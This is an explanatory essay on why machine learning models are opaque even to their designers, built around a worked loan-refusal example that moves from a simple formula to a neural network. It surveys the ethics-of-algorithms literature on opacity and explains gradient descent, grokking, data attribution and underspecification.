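# Why machine learning systems are opaque to their own designers, and what this means for explaining their decisions

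## How a learning system comes to make decisions

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer procedure works out a rule from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule as in older software. Lenders use it to judge who will repay, hospitals to flag patients at risk, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers to sort job applications. The same approach on a far larger scale produces large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some organisations now use these models for the same kinds of decision.

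Many machine learning systems are opaque, which means that a person cannot tell how or why they reached a given output. Often even the people who built the system, and can open every file in it, cannot tell. A research field called explainable AI studies the problem, and lawmakers have created duties to give reasons to the people affected by these systems' decisions. It is easiest to see where the difficulty arises by starting with a decision that is simple to explain.

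### A rule that anyone can read

Suppose a small lender decides on personal loans with a formula that an experienced credit officer wrote. The formula uses three input variables, or facts about the applicant: yearly income in tens of thousands, the share of that income already going to debt payments, and years in the current job.

score = 0.5 × income − 4 × debt share + 0.2 × years in job − 1

The lender approves applicants who score 0 or above. An applicant who earns 40,000, spends half of it on her debts and started her job two years ago enters the formula as 4, 0.5 and 2. Her income adds 2 points, her debts take away 2, her time in the job adds 0.4, and the constant at the end takes away 1. Her score is therefore −0.6, and the lender refuses her.

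The applicant can ask why she was refused, and a clerk can work out the answer on a sheet of paper. Her debts cancelled the points from her income, and her two years in the job did not make up the remaining point. With the same income and debts, she would have passed after five years in the job. If she thinks the rule is unfair, she can ask why debt counts for 4 and not 3, and the credit officer who chose the 4 can try to defend it.

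### The same rule, learned from old loans

Now suppose the credit officer retires. The lender has records of several thousand past loans, each listing the same three facts and whether the borrower repaid. An engineer keeps the shape of the formula but has a computer set its four numbers from the records. These numbers are the model's parameters (those used as multipliers are also called weights), and the records are its training data. The computer starts with arbitrary values. It compares the resulting scores with what the borrowers did, then adjusts the values slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats these two steps many times, usually choosing the adjustments by gradient descent.

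Reducing the mismatch requires a way to measure it, called the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give two common versions. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The squared loss is the square of the gap between the output and the truth. If a model outputs a chance of repayment between 0 and 1, an output of 0.9 for a borrower who did repay gives a squared loss of 0.01, and an output of 0.2 for the same borrower gives 0.64. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the old loans.

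Engineers then try the result on test data, a set of loans not used in training. If it predicts the outcomes of those loans well, they normally put it to use. If it does badly, they change some settings and train again. They can do all of this without knowing why the numbers came out as they did.

Suppose training returns exactly the credit officer's numbers. The applicant still scores −0.6, and the clerk can still explain the calculation to her in the same way. But no person chose the 4, so if asked why debt counts for so much, the lender can only reply that 4, together with the other three numbers, fitted the old loans best. Losing that person's reasons is a real but limited loss, because a learned rule can be as easy to follow as a hand-written one if it is as short.

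In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out that a lender or employer who screens people in this way has two algorithms. The screener, more often called the model, takes in the characteristics of a borrower or job applicant and returns a prediction. The trainer, more often called the learning algorithm, produces the screener. People write the learning algorithm, and a competent engineer can explain what each line of it does, but nobody writes the model's parameters. A company can therefore truthfully say that it understands its algorithm while a critic truthfully says that nobody does, because the company means the learning algorithm and the critic means the model.

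### In what sense the system is autonomous

Because the decision rule comes from data and not from a programmer's instructions, writers on the ethics of algorithms call such systems autonomous, or more carefully semi-autonomous. The term means that a procedure now does part of the work of setting the rule that people used to do. It does not imply that the system has a will or behaves erratically. The lender's finished model gives the same score to the same application every time.

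When a lender uses a learning system to assess applicants, people still make some of the decisions. Somebody at the lender chose repayment as the outcome to predict, and decided which years of loans to include, which facts about an applicant to record, how to count errors, and where to put the line between approval and refusal. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the screener, the algorithm that assesses applicants, follows mechanically from the choices that went into the trainer, the algorithm that produces the screener from past data. They are responding to the common fear that an algorithm might be doing "literally anything". They add that the two need different kinds of audit, which makes sense because an auditor can question the lender's staff about their choices but has to examine the screener by what it does with applicants.

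The argument is a good corrective to the claim that machines escape their makers' control by learning, but it shows less than it may seem to. A result can follow mechanically from a set of choices and still surprise everyone who made them. The lender's staff chose the training loans and the loss function, but they did not choose how heavily debt should count and could not have said before training how heavily it would.

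### From four parameters to 12,301

The formula gives each variable the same weight regardless of the others. But a large debt may be less worrying when the borrower has spent fifteen years in a secure job than when they started last month, and no choice of the four numbers can make the formula reflect that. To capture this, the lender's engineers replace the formula with a neural network and give it 20 input variables instead of three.

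A network consists of many small calculations called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the total. A common one leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into zero. The old lending formula, with its three weights, its constant of −1 and its cut-off at 0, is in effect a single neuron.

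The complication comes from arranging neurons in layers. The first layer works on the facts about the applicant, the second works on the outputs of the first, and a last neuron turns the outputs of the second into a score. Engineers call the layers before that last neuron "hidden", which only means that they produce intermediate values between the facts and the score. Engineers choose the number of layers and neurons, and training sets the weights and biases.

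The lender's network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each neuron in the first layer has 20 weights and a bias, which makes 2,100 parameters for the layer. Each neuron in the second has 100 weights and a bias, which makes 10,100. The final neuron has 100 weights and a bias, which adds 101. The network therefore has 12,301 parameters in total, and it is tiny by present standards.

The same applicant returns. A clerk enters her 20 facts, the network again produces −0.6, and the lender refuses her. She asks the same question.

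An engineer can show her all the parameters in a spreadsheet. She could even redo the calculation by hand, doing 12,100 multiplications in about 34 hours at ten seconds each, and get −0.6 again. But she would not have an answer like the clerk's, because no single number in the spreadsheet is equivalent to the old 4. Her income has a hundred weights, one for each neuron in the first layer, and some are likely to be positive and others negative. Each of those neurons passes its output to a hundred more, so her income can reach the score by 10,000 different routes. Some routes push the score up and some push it down. A route contributes nothing if a neuron along it outputs zero, and whether that happens depends on her other 19 facts as well.

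Researchers can summarize all this in a short statement, and many try to. But the summary is their own construction, so somebody has to check that it is faithful to what the network computed. The formula needed no such check, because the explanation and the calculation were the same thing.

Asking how the weights got their values doesn't help either. The engineer can say that each weight, together with 12,300 other parameters, reduced the loss on the old loans, but that is true of every weight. Stein and Raidl treat this as a separate kind of opacity, and observe that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learned.

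### Two senses of "black box"

People often call such a network a black box, meaning either that nobody can look inside it or that nobody has finished understanding what they see there. In November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany told the audience at a university "AI Day" that nobody, including computer scientists and employees of the big AI laboratories, fully understands how models like GPT or Claude work, and that these systems are black boxes. Henry, who was in the audience, objected in the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that this conflates the two claims. Someone who can only exchange text with a model through a company's interface cannot look inside it, but anyone who has the weights can.

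The lender's two systems show how far apart these claims are. Had the lender kept its four numbers secret, the formula would have been a black box to the applicant, though a child could have worked it, and publishing one line would have cured that. Publishing the 12,301 parameters of the network cures very little, since the lender's own engineers have had them all along. A court or a regulator can order access. Neither can order understanding that does not yet exist. (Jenna Burrell's division of opacity into three kinds, which many later writers adopted, counts a lack of technical training as a further cause.)

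Henry would rather not use "black box" for the second condition. He compares the network with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does, but he does not think that makes the worm a black box. His point about the wording is fair, and incomplete understanding is normal in a young science. But the applicant wants to know now why the lender turned her down, and the science may take years to mature.

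### What the developers of the largest models say

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, describe their own position in the second sense. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, did so in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He observed that a video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it in, whereas when a generative system summarises a financial document, its developers cannot say at any precise level why it chose one word over another. He quoted his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener supplies water and a trellis, but when they look inside, they find matrices of billions of numbers. Amodei also named mortgage assessment as a field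 where these models cannot be used because the law requires decisions to be explainable.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave much the same account seven months later. "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge," the company wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). It added that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. By September 2026, every frontier laboratory had a team studying what its own AI was doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that month that auditing the company's models was becoming really hard and would need new techniques.

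The companies that say they don't understand their own models have a commercial interest in the subject. Amodei said Anthropic hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, would give it an advantage in industries that pay for explanations. Still, a company gains little by exaggerating how poorly it understands its own product, and some outside researchers describe this lack of understanding in harsher terms.

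A recent challenge to this picture came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who had helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and had long been a pessimist. In a 26,000-word post, he argued that researchers had been misinterpreting networks that look tangled. For example, a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cars and cats, and Cammarata concluded that it was responding to a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that, after an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he now considered most neurons readable, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought this stretched the word too far.

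Other specialists were blunter, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. His figure can only be a rough judgement, since there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding. Cammarata conceded that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. An engineer who could correctly label all 201 neurons in the lender's network would know far more than anyone does now, but would still have to work out how they combined to refuse the applicant.

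## The 2016 map of ethical problems, and the kinds of opacity

Opacity is one of several complaints about decisions made by algorithms. By the mid-2010s, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists were also writing about biased data, discrimination, lost privacy and the difficulty of assigning blame, and they often failed to distinguish these problems. *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), by Mittelstadt, Allo and three others, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed this literature and mapped each concern to the step of a decision where it arises. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* later adopted the paper's six headings and much of its wording.

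### From data to evidence to action

In the 2016 map, an algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and that evidence triggers an action or gives somebody a reason to act. Because the algorithm does part of this work semi-autonomously, it is harder to say who is responsible for the consequences. At the lender in the previous section, the applicant's 20 facts are the data, her score of −0.6 is the evidence that she will not repay, and the refusal is the action.

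"The Ethics of Algorithms: Mapping the Debate" calls three of its six concerns epistemic because they involve the quality of the evidence and limit what anyone can know. Two others concern whether the action and its effects are right or wrong. The sixth, traceability, involves both. The paper uses "algorithm" broadly to mean the mathematical procedure, the program that carries it out, and that program as configured for a particular job. The term therefore covers both the learning algorithm and the model, which matters for the paper's explanation of opacity.

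### Six concerns about one refused loan

Suppose three in ten past borrowers with records like the applicant's failed to repay. Refusing her may be sound business, but seven in ten people like her would have repaid, and nothing in the records shows whether she is one of them. The 2016 map calls this inconclusive evidence. Statistical methods find correlations in a population, but the lender acts on one person. The correlation may not even reflect a cause, since people who apply after midnight might default more often without the hour being the cause. The harm the map links to inconclusive evidence is an unjustified action.

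The lender's 12,301 parameters are an example of inscrutable evidence, which leads to opacity. Anyone who uses data as evidence for a conclusion should be able to show how the data connect to it, but nobody can do that here.

Evidence can also be misguided, since a conclusion is only as good as the data behind it, and gaps in the data can introduce bias. The lender's records cover only people whom the retired credit officer approved. If he turned away nearly everyone who was self-employed, the network was trained on almost no self-employed borrowers, and its scores for them are guesses that look exactly like its other scores.

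Suppose instead that the data are good and the predictions accurate, but the network relies on postcodes, and most people in the postcodes it marks down belong to one ethnic minority. This is an unfair outcome, and it leads to discrimination. "The Ethics of Algorithms" argues that the fault can lie entirely in the effect on a protected group, even when the evidence is conclusive, open to scrutiny and well founded, so a lender cannot answer a charge of discrimination by proving that its model is accurate.

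Transformative effects are vaguer, because they can occur without any single decision being wrong. If every lender rewards long service in one job, people may stay in jobs they would otherwise leave. If lenders start buying records of what people read online, people may change what they read. The 2016 map classes these effects as threats to autonomy and privacy.

The last concern, traceability, arises once the applicant learns that her refusal was a mistake. A data broker supplied the figure for her debts, an outside firm trained the network, a manager set the cut-off and a clerk sent the letter, so each of them can point to someone else. (The authors draw here on the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued in 2004 that learning machines open a gap in responsibility.)

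### How inscrutable evidence hides the other faults

Inscrutable evidence has a special position among the problems on the map, because people need to see how a decision was made in order to find most of the others. The map nevertheless treats it as equal to the rest.

Suppose the applicant's debts take up 30% of her income, but the broker reported 50%. Under the old formula, she can see that debt counts for more than anything else, so she checks that figure first. Correcting it adds 0.8 points, which raises her score from −0.6 to 0.2, and she gets the loan. Under the network, the lender can still rerun her application with a corrected figure, but someone first has to suspect the right one of 20 facts. If two errors together changed the result, there are 190 pairs to consider.

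Bias is harder to spot for the same reason. A reader of the formula can see that it has no term for postcode, but in the network several harmless-looking facts may together serve as a proxy for it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the philosopher Vincent Müller, concludes that opacity makes bias worse, and adds that even an expert may not know what pattern a system has found, let alone how.

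However, some faults can be detected without looking inside the model. A lender that knows which applicants belong to a minority can compare refusal rates between groups. The comparison would reveal a disparity, but not which of the 20 facts produced it or whether the lender could remove it without losing accuracy. So opacity hides causes more than effects, at least for harms that show up in group statistics. Comparing groups would not reveal that a particular applicant was refused by mistake.

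### Access is only half of transparency

The usual response is to demand transparency, which Mittelstadt and colleagues break into two components, the accessibility of information and its comprehensibility to the people who receive it. A secret formula would become transparent if it were published, but people still can't comprehend a neural network after it is published.

Organisations may withhold access to keep a competitive advantage, protect national security or guard the privacy of the people in the data. Disclosure also makes a system easier to game. For example, applicants who know that each year in a job earns 0.2 points might misstate the date they started. The 2016 paper therefore warns against treating transparency as a cure for everything.

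They also claim that when a system learns its own rules, it is hard to predict how it will handle a new input and hard to explain afterwards how it made a particular decision. An engineer can run any application through the lender's network and get the score at once, but it is hard to say without running the network which sorts of applicant it will refuse. Even if all 20 facts about an applicant were yes-or-no answers, there would be 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a test set of a few thousand loans would cover only a small fraction of them.

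The 2016 paper also distinguishes oversight that is technically infeasible from oversight that fails because the overseers lack expertise, access or resources. A regulator with two analysts and 400 lenders to supervise has a staffing problem that money would solve, but even a well-funded regulator could not make sense of the lender's network. An organisation that describes a practical barrier as a technical one gives itself an excuse for not removing it, so it is worth checking which kind it faces.

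Mittelstadt and colleagues also count large hand-written systems as opaque, so on their view a system can be opaque without learning. A program may combine hundreds of rules in ways that a person can hardly follow by reading them, and big teams may work on it for years until nobody has an overview. (Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast all such systems with human decision-makers, who can in principle give their reasons when asked, though others dispute this contrast.) But somebody wrote each of those rules for a purpose, and a patient auditor could trace which ones applied to a given case, whereas the lender's network has no written rules to trace. By the paper's own distinction, the opacity of hand-written systems is mostly due to a shortage of time and people.

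### Burrell's three kinds, and what helps with each

Much of the map's account of opacity comes from Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity and argued that the right remedy depends on the form.

Companies and governments create one form of opacity by keeping their systems secret. The remedy is to disclose the system to the public or, if the secret has real value, to an independent auditor who examines it in confidence. Another form comes from technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it does not help them. Burrell suggests education, and intermediaries such as journalists who can read code on the public's behalf.

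The remaining form of opacity affects even experts with full access. It comes from a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises over many variables at once, and human reasoning, which works on a smaller scale and in terms of meanings. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of medical AI, calls this "cognitive mismatch". Someone who asks why the lender refused the applicant wants an answer in terms of things like debt and job security, but nothing in training required the network's weights to match such ideas. Disclosure and education therefore don't help. Burrell's options are to use simpler models or to keep machine learning out of the most critical decisions.

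One system can have all three kinds of opacity at once. Suppose a vendor sells a secret network to a small credit union with no engineers. A court orders the vendor to disclose the network, and the credit union hires a specialist to read it. Nobody discovers until then that the specialist cannot explain its decisions either. Campaigners against secrecy may therefore gain less from disclosure than they expected.

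The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks that this way of talking lets powerful people off too lightly. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable because people build them for a purpose and make choices and assumptions in doing so. He holds that one can always understand a system through its design and goals, or through its inputs and outputs, and that where it is a black box, existing power structures have made it one. This is a strong answer to an executive who says that nobody could have known what the system would do. Design documents and test results could also go far in helping a regulator decide whether the lender may use its network at all, but they would not tell the applicant why her own 20 facts came to −0.6.

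It would also be an exaggeration to call the mismatch permanent. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in practice, where a system has too many connections for anyone to work through, from opacity in principle, which it says will often arise because learning systems form their own patterns from data. The distinction is useful because size alone is no obstacle in a network that a person can recompute in 34 hours. The reason given for opacity in principle is less convincing, since people may still be able to describe a rule that no person wrote.

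Burrell's third kind also covers two problems that the law professor Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas distinguish in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They call a model inscrutable when people can inspect it but still not understand it, and nonintuitive when people can understand its rules but not make sense of the statistical relationships behind them. Suppose the lender's formula took half a point from anyone who filled in the form without capital letters. A clerk could explain a refusal in one line, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether it was fair. Explaining an inscrutable model requires a sensible description of its rules, and explaining a nonintuitive one requires an account of why the rules are what they are, which Selbst and Barocas would look for in records of how people developed the model. Simplifying a model doesn't solve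 the second problem and may reveal it for the first time.

### Müller's deep opacity

Müller added a kind of opacity that neither the map nor Burrell had singled out. In his view, people worry about opacity because they expect decision-makers to justify their decisions. A person who asks why a bank rejected her credit card application wants reasons, and a list of causes will not satisfy her. He also treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same formula can be opaque to an applicant and clear to a clerk.

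Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses "shallow opacity" for cases where the people affected by a decision don't know the reasons for it, but the institution could find out if it wanted to. "Standard opacity" is the black box, where the analysts don't know the reasons either. In "deep opacity", the analysts cannot know what a system might do, because nobody can say in advance everything that can be learned from a body of data.

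His example of unexpected discovery comes from hospitals, which monitor premature babies continuously and used to discard most of the readings after checking them for alarms. When researchers analysed the full stream, they found early signs of life-threatening conditions before any symptoms appeared. Discoveries in the lender's files could be less welcome. If the lender asks the applicant for permission to store two years of bank transactions, it cannot tell her what they might disclose about her health or politics once someone applies a better method or combines them with another dataset. Müller concludes that her consent is not properly informed and that the lender cannot honestly promise her anonymity.

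Deep opacity is also a real problem, but it is separate from the refused loan. It comes from keeping the transactions, so it would remain even if the lender returned to its four-number formula. The lender could remove it by deleting the transactions, without giving up the network.

Müller points to a different remedy, differential privacy, a family of methods that add calibrated random noise so that results reveal little about any individual. In one version, each person tosses a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question, and the toss decides whether they answer truthfully or at random. If 40% say yes, about 25 percentage points come from random answers and the other 15 come from the truthful half, so the true rate is about 30%. A single yes doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it. Differential privacy is attractive because it limits what even unforeseen future methods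 can extract.

### What the 2021 update kept and changed

*The Ethics of Algorithms* (2021), by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, revisited the map. The team came from the same research group and included two of the original five authors. They searched for work published between November 2016 and March 2020, found 4,891 papers and kept 118 for full review, plus 37 other articles and books. They retained the original diagram and all six concerns, which they judged to be still valid. Two of them were assessing their own work, but a major gap would probably have shown up in such a large literature.

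They admit only one omission, the growing interest in using algorithms for socially good ends. Most of their changes add to the old headings. Under opacity, they add badly structured code, a lack of tools for tracking large amounts of code and data, and malleability, meaning developers can keep reprogramming a system after release. For example, Google continuously revises its search algorithm, so an outsider's understanding of it soon goes out of date.

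They also reclassify transparency as a "pro-ethical condition", which can help or hinder other values but has no ethical worth by itself. Too much information can overwhelm people and make a system more opaque to them. Openness may also create a new inequality, because only people with good digital skills can use what an organisation discloses.

The update's discussion of traceability covers "agency laundering", which means distancing oneself from a suspect action by blaming the algorithm. Reporters from ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that Facebook's advertising system offered them an audience category called "Jew hater", with over 2,200 members. Facebook replied that algorithms had created such categories from what users typed into their profiles, and that it had never intended them to be used this way.

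The update is too optimistic about how much testing can explain. Tsamados and colleagues accept that developers struggle to follow why a learning system changed its rules, but say that outcomes need not be opaque, because developers can adjust the training settings and test the outputs. The lender's engineers will learn this way which settings produce more refusals, but they will still be unable to explain any individual refusal.

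### Where the map runs out

The map helps separate different complaints about automated decisions. A lender that cleans up its data has dealt with misguided evidence but may still discriminate. Explaining every refusal deals with inscrutability, but the lender may still be acting on a weak correlation. The map's other five headings cover problems that explanations may not fix.

It is much less informative about why opacity arises. Mittelstadt and colleagues, following Burrell, attribute opacity in machine learning to data with very many variables, complex code and decision rules that keep changing. The lender's network has 20 input variables, the code that runs it is simple enough for a competent programmer to write in an afternoon, and its rules stopped changing when training ended. Its engineers still cannot say why it refused the applicant, even though all three causes are absent or slight.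 The difficulty lies in how the network's 12,301 parameters act together. Calling these parameters "complex code" would stretch the term, since no programmer wrote them.

The 2016 map's broad use of "algorithm" partly explains this gap. The term covers both the procedure that learns and the model that decides, though people can understand either one without understanding the other. Philosophers have since made this distinction in several ways, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) collects some of them. Florian Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Anders Søgaard separates not knowing why training data gave the parameters their values from not knowing why a given input produces a given output. The applicant's question is of Søgaard's second kind, while an engineer who wonders why debt came to matter so much is asking about training.

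Even a lender with perfect records of training, down to the value of every parameter after every adjustment, could be unable to say why training produced this model and not another. The question about training may therefore not be the easier of the two. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), however, links opacity of training closely to what it calls accidental opacity, which organisations can and should reduce, and reserves "per se opacity" for the model's internal states. Better records would help a lender that has lost track of which loans it used or which settings it chose.

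## Why designers cannot say how training produced the model

The rule a computer uses to set a model's parameters fits on one line, and anyone with a calculator can check a single step. Working through one step helps show why the lender's engineers could not learn, even from perfect records of training, how the model came to give debt so much weight.

### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, repeats this calculation:

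w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, is a small number the engineer picks to keep the steps short.

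The lender's formula returns a score, so the engineer first converts it into a probability of repayment with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and the refused applicant's −0.6 becomes 0.354. The error of models of this kind is usually measured with the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

Suppose the four numbers stand at 0.5, −4, 0.2 and −1 when training reaches a past borrower with exactly the applicant's three facts. The credit officer had approved this borrower as an exception, and the borrower repaid. The model gave that outcome a probability of 0.354, so the loss is 1.04. Under the log loss, the gradient for each parameter is the model's error (0.354 − 1 = −0.646) multiplied by the input that goes with it. The constant counts as having an input of 1. With η = 0.01, the step makes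 these changes:

| Parameter | Input | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on income | 4 | 0.5 | +0.0258 | 0.5258 |
| Weight on debt share | 0.5 | −4 | +0.0032 | −3.9968 |
| Weight on years in job | 2 | 0.2 | +0.0129 | 0.2129 |
| Constant | 1 | −1 | +0.0065 | −0.9935 |

The same facts now score −0.46 instead of −0.60, and the loss falls to 0.95. All four numbers moved a little, so no single one accounts for the difference. The weight on income moved eight times as far as the weight on debt only because the borrower's income figure is eight times the debt figure. If the borrower had repaid thanks to a gift from a relative, the step would have been the same.

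### From one step to six billion changes

The next borrower in the records may have earned well and defaulted, which pushes the weight on income back down. If the lender has 5,000 loans and training goes through them 100 times, one loan at a time, training takes 500,000 steps. The final weight on debt is its starting value plus 500,000 small changes, most of which cancel out. In the network with 12,301 parameters, the same schedule can produce about 6 billion changes. An engineer who searched a log of these changes for the loans that made debt important would find that nearly every loan contributed.

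This hardly matters for the four-number formula. Its loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so training ends in about the same place wherever it starts. Engineers usually pick the starting values with a random seed, a number that determines all of a program's "random" choices. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that once the training data are fixed, the seed has a negligible effect on logistic regression, the type of model the lender's formula has become. The engineer can therefore ignore the half-million steps and say that these four numbers fit the records best.

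A network's loss has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started and what happened during training. Other sets of numbers would have fitted the data equally well, so designers cannot explain why training produced this set by saying that it fits best.

### Training as a complex system

Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" for a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training and what effects those changes have. They argue that training resembles the complex systems natural scientists study, such as weather or animal populations. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the state of the system, the update rule to the law governing how that state changes, and the training data to the system's environment.

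They acknowledge an obvious weakness in the comparison. A meteorologist never knows the exact state of the atmosphere, but an engineer has the exact weights and the exact rule. They argue that engineers instead lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee roughly what a set-up will lead to without running it, and to steer it. They attribute this lack to three properties of training.

One reason is that the result of training can depend heavily on the starting point. In a simple model of animal populations, a population that starts at 0.51 of its maximum is at 0.53 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996. Stein and Raidl cite experiments on neural networks in which researchers changed only the range or spread of the random starting weights. In one, the change determined whether the network learned at all. In another, it altered the error rate on test data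 by up to 12 percentage points.

These experiments concern the recipe for drawing the starting weights, and provide little evidence about what happens when two networks use the same recipe but draw slightly different numbers. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect faded rapidly as training went on, so much of the sensitivity belongs to an early "chaotic" phase.

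Another property is feedback, meaning that each change to the parameters affects the next. In the worked step, the change to the weight on debt depended on the error of −0.646, which depended on all four parameters. After those parameters changed, a second identical borrower would produce an error of −0.614 and a slightly smaller step. Stein and Raidl suggest that such loops may be why researchers struggle to find a workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks evolve. Researchers instead train networks and observe the results, and some of their published findings could not be reproduced when others repeated the work. However, feedback alone cannot make training opaque, because the four-number formula also has it and training still produces the same four values every time.

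The last property is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. In a 2009 experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its accuracy on new images depended on whether it was trained on easy, regular shapes first, and for how long. In a 2017 experiment, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang imperceptibly altered one training image, and the retrained model reversed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the change to cause errors, so the result doesn't show how much a typical training example matters.

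### A surprise that researchers later learned to control

OpenAI researchers Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many example sums a language model needs before it can add new numbers. Their models memorised the examples and failed on new ones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), they then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours.

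Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a model's performance on new problems could jump from chance to perfect long after it had mastered the training data. Engineers who see perfect results on the training data and guesswork on new data normally conclude that the model has overfitted, meaning that it has memorised its examples, and stop training. The researchers had not expected the jump, even though they had full access to the model, the data and the code.

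Later work partly explained grokking. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) compared networks by the overall size of their weights. Networks fitted the training data whenever their weights were above some minimum size, but did well on new data only when the weights were within a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorise the training data quickly but generalise much later, because its weights take a long time to shrink into that range. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and removed it from the arithmetic-like tasks where it had first appeared.

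Explaining the delay does not show what a network has learned by the end of it. Quanta Magazine (2024) described how Neel Nanda worked out the method one such network used for clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. A team at MIT then found that networks trained on this task do not always learn that method.

### Is some of this opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. They argue that sensitivity and feedback are part of how networks learn, so removing them would change the learning. They add that the search for ways to reduce opacity might be "a pipe dream" unless researchers build interpretable learning algorithms from the outset.

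The premise is sound, but it supports only a weaker conclusion. Forecasters have become much better at predicting the weather even though the atmosphere is as chaotic as ever. Similarly, Liu and colleagues learned to induce and prevent grokking without removing any of the three properties.

A more direct challenge comes from Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025), a method for predicting how one particular model would have turned out with different training data. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the model's output would respond to a small change in each weight. It does this by computing a metagradient, which is a gradient taken through the entire training run. Suppose the method estimates that three old loans contributed −0.05, −0.02 and +0.01 to the refused applicant's score of −0.60. Their total contribution is −0.06, so without them her score should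 be about −0.54. In tests on language and image models, such predictions were nearly perfect.

According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a metagradient takes about as much computation as the training run itself, though one calculation then covers every possible set of removed examples for a given output. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reported results for models of up to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading language models. Engineers also had to modify the learning algorithms so that metagradients would give useful predictions.

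Even so, *MAGIC* undermines the idea that nobody can trace an output back through training. The lender could, in principle, give the applicant a list of 5,000 old loans with the effect of each on her score. The list would detail the causes of her refusal but would hardly give her a reason for it. The effects would also be calculated for fixed starting weights, so she could not learn from them what decision another run of the same program would have produced. Stein and Raidl have a stronger case about foresight, because engineers still have to train a network to find out most of what it will do.

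### Different models with the same test score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called a training set-up underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data but differ in other ways.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If the growth rate is 0.3 a day, β could be 0.5 with D at 5, or 0.4 with D at 10. Both pairs fit the early data equally well but imply different epidemics later on. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated data, the starting value of D affected the forecast, and forecasts of the peak could differ by orders of magnitude.

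They then trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, two networks typically gave different labels about 16% of the time.

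The seed also affected social biases. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that were about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. They measured how strongly each version associated different occupations with women and compared this with the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. An employer who picked a version by its test score would not have known how strongly it relied on gender.

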